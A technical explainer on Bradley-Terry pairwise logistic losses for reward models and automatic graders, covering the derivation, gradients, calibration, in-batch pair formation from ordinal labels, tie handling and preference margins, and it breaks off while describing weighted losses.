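# Bradley-Terry pairwise ranking losses: training scores to agree with observed orderings in reward modelling, grading and other scoring tasks

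## The Bradley-Terry model and its pairwise loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score and uses the difference between two items' scores to calculate the probability that one wins a comparison with the other. Statisticians have long used it to rank chess players, foods and sports teams. In machine learning, it supplies a training loss, a measure of error that training reduces. The loss is small when a model gives the higher score to whichever of two items people preferred. Developers use this loss mostly to train reward models, which score an AI system's responses, and some now add it when training automatic graders and other scoring systems.

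A grader has to output a numerical mark, and a reward model has to output a number that a later stage of training tries to increase. But the trustworthy evidence often consists of comparisons. A person who could not say whether an answer deserves 6.5 or 7 out of 10 may easily say which of two answers is better. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recommends comparisons for experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available". He came to the subject through taste tests, in which judges tire quickly and find the work easier with few samples at a time.

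A score is the single number a model gives an item, such as a response, an essay or an image. An ordinal label assigns an item to one of a set of ordered levels, which need not be evenly spaced. An essay at level 2 is better than an essay at level 1, but the difference between them need not equal the difference between levels 0 and 1. The score gap of a pair is the score of the better item minus the score of the other. If a model gives the better essay 1.4 and the worse one 0.9, the gap is 0.5. A negative gap means the model has ranked the pair in the wrong order. Training on comparisons makes scores agree with an ordering, but leaves open whether they mean anything beyond it.

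### Strengths and scores

In its original form the model gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Machine learning uses the same model but takes the logarithm of the strength, sᵢ = ln pᵢ, as the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by pᵢ leaves only the ratio pⱼ/pᵢ, which equals e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), so

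P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 88 per cent. Scores, unlike strengths, can be negative, which suits a neural network whose output can be any number.

Ernst Zermelo published the model first, in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). He wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently derived the same formula in 1952. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, observes that the main researchers of the 1950s never cited Zermelo and may not have known his paper, though they developed nearly the same algorithm. Elo chess ratings also rest on this model. Bradley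 and Terry preferred to interpret the model in logarithmic form. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces a passage in which they advise readers to judge differences between items on the logarithms, because these lie on a linear scale.

A fitted Bradley-Terry model gives a win probability for every pair of items, including pairs that were never compared. In one of Bradley's examples, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. They preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 per cent. The fitted strengths for versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which give version 2 an 83 per cent chance of beating version 1. They also give version 3 a 62 per cent chance of beating version 4, although no taster compared those two.

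That last figure comes entirely from the assumption that odds multiply along a chain. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces one statement of this assumption to the statistician I. J. Good. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. In terms of scores, the gaps add up. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model describes them all with n−1 free numbers. However, no set of scores can represent preferences that run in a circle, a complaint that critics also make about reward models. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests. Where it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges reacted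 to it.

### Deriving the model from noisy judgement

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple model of how a judge compares two items. Suppose the judge perceives the true scores sᵢ and sⱼ with independent errors, as bᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢ and bⱼ = sⱼ + εⱼ, and prefers the item with the higher perceived score. Suppose also that the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

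The probability that the judge perceives item j below some value x is then exp(−pⱼ e^(−x)), with pⱼ = e^(sⱼ) as before. The density of perceiving item i exactly at x is the derivative of the same expression for i, which is pᵢ e^(−x) exp(−pᵢ e^(−x)). Item i wins if the judge perceives it at some x and perceives j below that x, so the two expressions multiply, and the total over all x is

P(i beats j) = ∫ pᵢ e^(−x) exp(−(pᵢ + pⱼ) e^(−x)) dx

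The function inside the integral is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength pᵢ + pⱼ. Every density integrates to 1, so the integral equals pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Replacing the Gumbel errors with Gaussian ones gives the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological explanation for each choice. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, the errors tend towards the Gaussian, and if it is the largest of them, the errors tend, for many kinds of stimuli, towards the Gumbel. The two fitted models are usually very similar, so there is no need to settle which explanation is true of human judges. Bradley preferred the logistic version because it had more extensions.

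The derivation also shows what unit the scores are in. If the errors are β times as wide, the probability becomes σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/β). Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scores, so in practice the fitted scores are already divided by β. A score gap is therefore measured relative to how inconsistent the judges are. Two essays can be 3 apart because one is far better, or because one is slightly worse in a way that nearly every reader notices, such as a missing last paragraph, and comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases.

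*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) interprets the noise slightly differently for reward models. Every response has one true value, and each human annotator adds a personal bias to it. This bias fully determines the annotator's choice between two given responses, so the randomness comes from drawing one annotator out of a population. On this reading, a predicted 73 per cent is the share of annotators who would prefer one response to the other, rather than a measure of one annotator's uncertainty.

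### Rating a fixed list and scoring unseen items

Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all had a fixed list of items and wanted a score for each. Public arenas that rank language models do the same today. People vote between answers from two models, and the arena fits one score to each model. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model therefore took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is enough to estimate its score well.

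In reward modelling, by contrast, the items are individual responses to individual prompts, and a typical dataset compares each response only once. This gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, whereas Sun and colleagues show that estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons in theory. Finite estimates exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A response with one win and no other comparisons fails this condition, and its best-fitting score is infinitely far above its opponent's.

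The solution is to compute each item's score from its features, s = r(x), instead of fitting a separate score for each item. Training then adjusts the function r. In 1973 Springall made the score a weighted sum of features, which turns the problem into ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two items' features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Because all items share the same parameters, training on a comparison between two responses also shifts the scores of similar responses, including ones that no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the features and training comes close to the best possible fit.

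A chess player's rating summarises that player's own games, whereas a reward model predicts a new response's score from how similar it is to responses in the training data. The prediction can be badly wrong if the training data contained nothing similar.

*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) brought this second use to neural networks with RankNet, a system for ordering web search results. Human raters had graded some of the pages for each query from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match), and ungraded pages counted as 0. The researchers paired pages for the same query and trained on 3,464,289 pairs from 384,314 pages. A network with ten hidden units scored 0.488 on a measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect order. The best of four rival methods scored 0.460. According to Microsoft Research's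 retrospective *RankNet*, the system was the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that the company shipped in its search engine.

Three of the four rival methods learned the boundaries between rating levels as well as an order. Burges and colleagues deliberately left the boundaries out. People who use a search engine see only a ranked list, so learning the levels would mean solving "an unnecessarily hard problem". This argument holds for search but not for a grader that has to return a level.

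### The loss and its gradient

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the model, selects the parameters under which the observed outcomes are most probable. For independent comparisons the probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. With d for the score gap, each comparison contributes

L(d) = −ln σ(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

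This is the pairwise logistic loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives both forms, which are equal and both appear in the literature. The loss takes one line of code, which subtracts the two scores, applies the log of the logistic function, averages over the batch and changes the sign. The order matters because, as Lambert notes, maximising the average probability is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability.

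The derivative of the loss ln(1 + e^(−d)) with respect to the gap d is −e^(−d)/(1 + e^(−d)), which simplifies to −(1 − σ(d)). Since d is the better item's score minus the other's, the gradient is −(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the better item's score and +(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the other's. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the better item's score and lowers the other's. Both gradients have size 1 − σ(d), which is the probability the model assigned to the opposite of the observed ordering.

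In a neural network the same factor multiplies the difference between two ordinary gradients. For any parameter θ, with s₁ as the better item's score and s₂ as the other's,

∂L/∂θ = −(1 − σ(d)) × (∂s₁/∂θ − ∂s₂/∂θ)

Burges and colleagues computed this by running the network on the first item, storing the results, running it on the second and combining the two sets of results. Because the network processes one item at a time, a model trained on pairs can later score a single essay or response.

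| Score gap | Probability given to the observed outcome | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

A pair in the wrong order by 1 produces about six times the gradient of a pair in the right order by 2, so the pairs that the model has wrong or barely right influence training most. Suppose the better essay has score 1 and the worse one has score 2. If the scores were the parameters, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 would move them to 1.073 and 1.927. The gap would shrink from −1 to about −0.85, and many such steps would reverse the order.

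As the row for a gap of 0 shows, a model that gives every item the same score has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on every pair. An average loss that stays near 0.693 therefore suggests that the model has learned little. It isn't proof, because a model with a gap of just 0.1 on every pair has a loss of 0.644 and still orders every pair correctly. The loss depends on the size of the gaps as well as their direction, so a model can have a lower loss and make more ordering errors. For example, a model with a gap of 3 on nine pairs out of ten and −3 on the tenth has an average loss of only 0.349, but its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is 90 per cent.

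For badly misordered pairs, the logistic loss is almost a straight line, and its gradient never exceeds 1. Burges and colleagues expected this to make training more robust to wrong labels than a quadratic penalty would. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* lists such a penalty, max(0, 1 − d)², for the ranking method GBRank, where d is the gap. At a gap of −10 its gradient has size 22, so one mislabelled pair could outweigh dozens of correctly labelled ones. For correctly ordered pairs, the loss used by RankSVM, max(0, 1 − d), is exactly zero once the gap passes 1, but the logistic loss never reaches zero. At a gap of 5 it is still 0.007, with a gradient of about the same size, and it keeps falling slightly as the gap widens.

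### The free constant

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant c to every score leaves it unchanged, because (sᵢ + c) − (sⱼ + c) = sᵢ − sⱼ. Three essays scored 0, 1 and 2 would have the same losses and gradients if they were scored 100, 101 and 102. *RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for training one ranking model to imitate another, notes the same property in several popular ranking losses.

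In the strength form, adding c to every score means multiplying every strength by e^c. Statisticians remove this freedom to shift the scores by adopting a convention. Zermelo fixed the sum of the strengths, as did Bradley and Terry. Fang and colleagues list two modern conventions, making the scores sum to zero or giving one reference item a score of zero. The basic reward-model code in Lambert's book has no such rule. Its last layer adds a bias term, a single learned number, to every score. The bias cancels out of the difference between any two scores, so it receives no gradient from the loss and keeps its initial value unless some other part of the training changes it.

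RankNet compared pages only within a query, and reward-model datasets usually compare responses only to the same prompt. With such comparisons, the scores for each query or prompt can shift by a different constant without changing the loss, for example up by 5 for one prompt and down by 5 for another. Shared parameters may keep the levels roughly comparable across prompts, but the loss doesn't require it, so a response with score 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with score 1 on another.

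Unlike adding a constant to all the scores, doubling them changes the loss, because it doubles the gaps and turns a 73 per cent prediction into an 88 per cent one. Comparisons therefore provide information about the size of the gaps but not the overall level of the scores.

### Order agreement, scale calibration and probability calibration

Authors describe scores as "calibrated" in at least three senses, and a model can satisfy one without the others.

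*REC-CBM* (2026), a system for grading open-ended answers against a rubric, applies a pairwise logistic loss to ordinal rubric levels under the name "ordinal pairwise concept calibration". The loss rewards higher scores for answers with higher levels. "Calibration" here refers to order, and "order agreement" is a plainer name for the property that the loss trains directly.

Scale calibration also requires the score itself to match the label scale, so that a predicted 2 means level 2. *Explain then Rank* (2024), a paper on document-ranking models, states that popular pairwise losses do not provide this calibration because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

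A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) gives the example of a recommender system, where the user should want about 80 of every 100 items scored at 0.8. Ranking models are often poorly calibrated even when their order is good, and engineers usually correct the values after training. With a Bradley-Terry loss, the probabilities apply to pairs rather than single items, so among pairs where the model gives one side an 80 per cent chance, that side should win 80 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends calibration to whole rankings and distinguishes a strict version, which checks the full set of predicted probabilities, from a weaker one, which checks the probability of one ranking at a time. The two versions are equivalent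 for two items, because the probability of one ranking determines the probability of the other.

An invented example shows how the senses differ. Three essays have levels 0, 1 and 2. A large panel of readers prefers the better essay 73 per cent of the time when the levels differ by one, and 88 per cent of the time when they differ by two.

| Scores for levels 0, 1, 2 | Order agreement | Scale calibration | Probability calibration |
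|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5, 6, 7 | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | yes | no | no: 52 per cent predicted for neighbouring levels, 73 observed |
| 1, 1, 1 | no | no | yes: always 50 per cent, and correct if the pairs come in random order |

The last row is a warning about probability calibration taken alone, since a model that cannot tell the essays apart still passes.

The first row passes every test only because the panel happened to disagree at the right rate. Often there is no panel and developers form the pairs from the ordinal labels, so the essay at level 2 always beats the essay at level 1. Scores of 1 and 2 would match the labels perfectly but imply only a 73 per cent chance of that win. With such pairs, no finite scores can satisfy both scale calibration and probability calibration, and the pairwise logistic loss keeps falling as the score gaps widen beyond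 the steps between the labels.

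## Forming pairs from ordinal labels within a batch

A grading dataset usually has one ordinal label for each item and no comparisons. To train on such data with the pairwise logistic loss, developers compare the labels inside each batch, the small group of items a model processes between parameter updates. Labels take much less time to collect than comparisons. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and to compare them in pairs. Rating took about 7 hours of expert time in total, and comparing took about 108. Each expert rated 50 paintings, and those 50 labels imply an order or a tie for all 1,225 possible pairs, twice as many as the 612 that the experts compared directly.

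### The procedure

For a batch of B items, the calculation takes a few lines:

```
scores = model(items)             # one score per item: B model passes
gaps   = scores[i] - scores[j]    # for every i and j: a B × B table
keep   = labels[i] > labels[j]    # true where item i has the higher label
if keep is false everywhere: skip this loss for the batch
loss   = average of ln(1 + exp(-gaps)) over the true entries of keep
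```

The strict inequality puts each pair in the pair set once, with the higher-labelled item first, and excludes ties, which here means pairs with equal labels. Without the fourth line, a batch containing only ties would cause a division of zero by zero, and the invalid result could spread to every model parameter.

Some code lists each untied pair in both directions, with the sign reversed in one of them. *Prompt-Conditioned FiLM and Multi-Scale Fusion on MedSigLIP for Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment* (Demiroglu, Unal et al., 2025) defines its pair set this way for a model that scores the quality of CT scans. Listing each pair twice doubles the summed loss but leaves the average unchanged.

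For a batch of B items, the model runs B times, and comparing all the scores takes about B² subtractions. For 64 items, that means 64 runs of a large network and 4,096 subtractions, which take almost no time by comparison. Running the network separately on both members of each pair could take up to 4,032 runs.

Memory limits the batch size, because training has to store the network's intermediate results for all B items. Developers commonly work around this with gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. For most losses this gives nearly the same result as one large batch, but with in-batch pairs it loses comparisons, because items in different small batches are never compared. Demiroglu and colleagues used batches of 4 and accumulated two at a time, so each update used at most 12 pairs, whereas a single batch of 8 can supply up to 28.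 A developer can recover the missing pairs by scoring all the items without storing intermediate results, calculating the gradient for each score from all the pairs, and then running the items again in small groups to apply those gradients. This requires one extra run per item.

### Counting the pairs

Let n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on be the number of items at each level. The table of gaps has B² entries. Of these, n₀² + n₁² + n₂² + … compare items with equal labels, including each item with itself. The remaining entries come in mirrored twos, so the number of pairs in the pair set is

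|P| = (B² − Σ nₖ²) / 2

For a batch of 8 with 2 items at level 0, 3 at level 1 and 3 at level 2, the formula gives (64 − 4 − 9 − 9)/2 = 21 usable pairs out of 28. Of the 21, 15 are one level apart (2 × 3 between levels 0 and 1, and 3 × 3 between levels 1 and 2) and 6 are two levels apart. No other split of 8 items over three levels gives more usable pairs.

The loss pushes some items' scores harder than others. At the start of training, when the scores are about equal, every pair has a gradient of size 0.5, which averaging divides by 21. The total push on an item's score is therefore 0.5/21 times the difference between the number of items it should beat and the number it should lose to.

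| Level | Items | Pairs as the better item | Pairs as the worse item | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −0.143 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.024 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | +0.119 |

The scores of items at level 1 barely move, because the gradients from their pairs with higher and lower items nearly cancel. They end up in the middle mainly because the other scores move away.

A batch with 1 item at one level and 7 at another has only 7 pairs, and the single item is in all of them. If it has the higher label, its score gets a push of +0.5, about four times the largest upward push in the table. If a grader gave it level 2 by mistake and it belongs at level 1 with the others, every pair in the batch is false. The same mistake in the batch of 2, 3 and 3 would make 3 of the 21 pairs false.

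Uneven batches are common because real labels are uneven. If 90 per cent of a dataset's items share a level, a random batch of 8 has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of containing only that level, which leaves no ordered pairs to train on. The chance is 66 per cent for batches of 4 and 3 per cent for batches of 32. These empty batches can also distort the training log. If the code records a zero for each one, a model that gives every item the same score shows an average loss of 0.39 with batches of 8, instead of 0.693, and a developer could easily mistake the lower figure for progress.

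### Averaging and sampling

Averaging the loss over the pairs in each batch gives every batch equal weight, however many pairs it has. A pair in a 7-pair batch then counts three times as much as a pair in a 21-pair batch, so the extra weight goes to batches where one wrong label does the most damage. Dividing each batch's total loss by a fixed number, such as 28, gives every pair equal weight, but the size of the update then varies with the mix of labels, and batches with few pairs have little effect. A fixed divisor seems the better default when labels are noisy and some levels are rare. Averaging keeps the loss on a steady scale, which makes it easier to balance against a second loss.

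With a rubric, an answer may have separate labels for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity. *REC-CBM* averages the loss over the pairs within each dimension, then over the dimensions that have at least one pair in the batch. This stops a dimension with many pairs from outweighing one that has few pairs because nearly every answer has full marks. However, a dimension with 7 pairs that all involve the same answer then has as much influence as one with 21 varied pairs. The weights also change from batch to batch. If only two of five dimensions have any pairs, each counts for half of the loss.

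A developer can fix the number of items from each level instead of drawing the whole batch at random. With 2, 3 and 3 items from the three levels, every batch has 21 pairs with different labels. However, if level 0 makes up 5 per cent of the data but fills 2 of every 8 places, each of its items appears five times as often as it would under random sampling, and so does any wrong label among them. If a second loss trains the model to predict the level itself, that loss is also computed on batches in which level 0 is far too common. Where memory allows, drawing larger batches at random avoids both problems.

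### Many pairs from few judgements

When eight labels yield 21 pairs, those pairs are not independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs largely determine one another, since in a ranking of nine responses the 8 comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28.

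When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appeared in 8 pairs, so one pass could use it in 8 separate updates. The researchers then treated all the pairs from a prompt as a single example within a batch. The model had to process each response only once, the overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. Their loss divides by the number of pairs for the prompt, so a ranking of four counts as much as a ranking of nine, and each pair from the ranking of four counts six times as much as a pair from the ranking of nine.

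Forming pairs inside the batch has the same advantage, since each item goes through the model once per batch however many pairs it belongs to. Writing out all the pairs in advance would bring the problem back on a larger scale. A thousand essays spread evenly over three levels give about 333,000 untied pairs, with each essay in about 667 of them, but all these pairs come from only a thousand judgements.

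### Ratings and direct comparisons

Forming pairs from labels assumes that a person who gave one answer a 5 and another a 4 would also prefer the first if the two were side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently of the ratings, compared pairs of responses to the same instruction, with "equal" as a possible answer. The researchers turned the ratings into orderings and checked them against the comparisons. The two disagreed in 59.4 per cent of 500 human cases and 58 per cent of 42,000 cases judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round, but its detailed results support this order.)

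These totals depend heavily on ties. The researchers counted "equal" as a third answer, so a pair with equal ratings counted as a disagreement if one item narrowly won the comparison.

| Ratings against direct comparison | Humans | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
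| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Outright reversals are therefore a small part of the total, but that total includes pairs with equal ratings, which a developer would leave out of the pair set. Among the remaining pairs, human comparisons confirmed the order given by the ratings in 46 per cent of cases, judged the responses equal in 30 per cent and reversed the order in 24 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons confirmed the order in only about a third of cases and reversed it in about a fifth.

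Some of this is ordinary inconsistency that would appear even if the method stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7 per cent agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others, with half credit where only one side answered "equal". Individuals are also inconsistent over time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time.

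The test was also hard because about 80 per cent of the responses had ratings above 4, so many pairs were close in quality. The pairs on which the two methods disagreed were closer than the rest. Still, the methods sometimes led people to weigh different things. In one case, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down for its density.

Later tests with newer AI judges found the same kind of conflict at very different rates. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the same rule for ties and measured 23.3 per cent disagreement over 10,800 pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. Its data were balanced so that every rating level was equally common, which probably left fewer equal ratings than in the earlier study. The paper's own method replaces a single mark out of 5 with an average over a finer scale, weighted by the probability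 that the judge gives to each mark, and also changes how the judge settles ties in comparisons. This reduced disagreement to 14.9 per cent, so part of the conflict comes from coarse marks.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested thirteen models as judges, averaging two scores for each answer. When two answers clearly differed in quality, the higher-scored one also won the direct comparison in 46 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they were similar in quality, the range was 20 to 42 per cent. Random ordering would give 50 per cent, so the low figures probably include many pairs with equal average scores, which could not count as agreement. Across these studies, the difference in quality between the paired answers seems to affect agreement at least as much as the choice of judge.

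A disagreement between the two methods does not show which one is wrong. The painting study offers some evidence in favour of comparisons, since the same experts used both methods on the same paintings. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into a win, loss or tie for the 612 pairs in each category that the experts had also compared. All five experts agreed on 42.4 per cent of pairs when they compared them directly and on 28.7 per cent when the order came from their ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Agreement was therefore higher for comparisons but not high for either method, and it is only indirect evidence that the experts are right.

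The choice between ratings and comparisons also affects the trained model, or at least how good it looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the chosen responses against those of a stronger model. When they judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate from 33.9 to 45.1 per cent, and the ratings-trained one raised it to 39.2 per cent. When they judged by rating, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the ratings-trained one gained 5. The two reward models also used different losses, but a version that converted the ratings into pairs showed the same pattern. Comparisons are therefore not necessarily the better evidence for a product that has to return a rating.

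### Pairs across questions and graders

Many datasets contain answers to several questions, and the loss can compare all the answers in a batch or only answers to the same question. Comparing across questions gives more pairs. Eight answers drawn at random from a hundred equally common questions contain on average only 0.28 pairs that share a question, so comparing only within questions requires batches built around one question or a few. Comparing across questions also puts the scores for different questions on a common scale, whereas a loss that compares only within questions doesn't change when a constant is added to all of one question's scores. *REC-CBM*, unlike RankNet, compares all the answers in the batch.

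If a batch includes pairs across questions, a model can learn to recognise the question instead of judging the answer. Suppose a batch has four answers to a hard question, two at level 0 and two at level 1, and four to an easy question, two at level 1 and two at level 2. Pairing answers with different labels gives 8 pairs within a question and 12 across questions. In all 12, the answer to the easy question has the higher label. A model could order these 12 correctly by scoring every answer to the easy question higher, and would learn nothing from them about answer quality. A developer who uses such pairs should therefore measure pairwise accuracy within questions as well as overall.

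Pairs across questions are also valid only if a level means the same thing on every question. A shared rubric with levels such as "partly correct" gives some reason to assume this, but marks that teachers set relative to each class give almost none. Direct comparisons made only within categories cannot rank items across them. The experts in the painting study compared landscapes only with landscapes, for example, so Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to put the categories on one scale.

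Graders differ, just as questions do. In the same study, experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, since each category had its own panel. But if a strict grader marked one essay and a lenient grader marked another, the difference between the labels may reflect the graders more than the essays. If the dataset records who gave each label, restricting pairs to the same grader removes this problem, just as restricting them to the same question removes differences in difficulty. Averaging several graders' labels for each item is safer but costs more.

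### Requiring a minimum label gap

A minimum label gap keeps only pairs whose labels differ by, say, two levels or more. The argument for it is that small differences between labels are often mistakes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had AI judges rate each response ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. Suppose that one label in five is wrong, always by one level and equally often in each direction, on a scale long enough that the ends don't matter. Then 17 per cent of pairs with labels one level apart would be false, with the items truly equal in 16 per cent and in the reverse order in 1 per cent. Only 1 per cent of pairs with labels two levels apart would be false, all of them because the items are truly equal.

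Evidence from direct comparisons also suggests that close pairs are less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it "much" better, and in 17 of 29 where they had called it "slightly" better. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. AI judges show something similar. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT models scored two responses to each question, and the average difference between the responses' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still named winners when they had to choose, but on questions with almost no difference in score, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

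Discarding such pairs may do little harm if the aim is a good overall ranking, because swapping two neighbours barely changes a long list. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the close comparisons responsible for most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking.

A minimum gap between labels makes sense on a scale of 0 to 100, where a difference of 2 points may be noise. It suits a grader with a few levels less well, because most of that grader's useful decisions are between neighbouring levels. In the batch with 2, 3 and 3 items at the three levels, a minimum gap of two leaves 6 of the 21 pairs and drops all three level 1 items from the loss, so nothing in the loss would place a level 1 essay between the other two groups. On a scale of three levels, collecting a second label for doubtful items, or giving close pairs less weight, is likely to be better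 than removing those pairs.

### Dropping ties or pulling tied scores together

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them, as the pseudocode does. Bansal and colleagues also removed every "equal" comparison before training, reasoning that the loss cannot learn from them. This can discard a lot of data, since 47 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons were equal.

The alternative is to treat a tie as half a win for each side. The loss for a tied pair with gap d becomes the average of the losses for the two possible outcomes,

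T(d) = −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

The loss for a tied pair is lowest when the gap d between the two scores is 0. Its gradient with respect to d is σ(d) − ½, so it pulls the scores together. At a gap of 2, the gradient is 0.38, more than three times the 0.12 that pushes the scores apart when a pair with the same gap is correctly ordered. Elo ratings use the same rule. In one of the two methods Zhao and colleagues used to turn comparisons into scores, a tie initially moved about 7 points from a painting with a 73 per cent expected chance of winning to its opponent.

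Whether this pull is right depends on what produced the tie. If a person compares two answers and calls them equally good, that is evidence that their scores should be close. But two essays with the same ordinal label may differ greatly in quality, especially if the scale is coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, and 67 per cent of pairs had identical scores. When GPT-5 was asked to compare two responses directly, it almost always picked a winner, even though it could answer "tie", and its choices recovered real differences that the equal scores had hidden. Pulling the scores of those tied pairs together would have trained the model to ignore these differences.

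Other ties come from a judge's bias towards one position. Researchers often show an AI judge each pair twice, in both orders, and record a tie if its choice changes. Bansal and colleagues produced their AI judge's "equal" answers this way. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) applied this kind of test to four models that judged how relevant passages were to a search query, and found tie rates from about 24 to over 45 per cent. The rates rose as the human labels got closer, as expected of real ties. But the models also treated the best passages and unacceptable ones as equivalent in nearly a third of cases. Such ties reflect the judge much more than the passages, so dropping them is safer.

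The batch of 2, 3 and 3 has 7 tied pairs and 21 untied ones, while the batch with 1 item against 7 has the reverse. If one average covers all 28 pairs, the untied pairs in the second batch have a quarter of the influence they would have alone. A model that cannot yet distinguish the levels can satisfy every tied pair by giving all items the same score. Developers who want to use ties can average them separately and give that average a small weight, so that ties within a common level don't make the other levels harder to separate.

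## Using judgements of how much better, and ties

Annotators who compare two responses can often say how much better one is, and many datasets record this as a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better". The plain pairwise logistic loss ignores the grade and depends only on the score gap. Some developers use the grade only to filter pairs. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four grades of preference for its Llama 3 models, then merged the top two and discarded every pair with a weaker grade.

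### Margins, weights and soft targets

Meta had tried something less wasteful a year earlier. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the previous family of models, subtracts a margin m from the score gap d:

L = −ln σ(d − m)

The margin grows with the strength of the preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's margins as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With these margins, a "significantly better" pair with a score gap of 3 has the same gradient as a "negligibly better" pair with a gap of 0.

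Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by a weight w instead:

L = −w ln σ(d)

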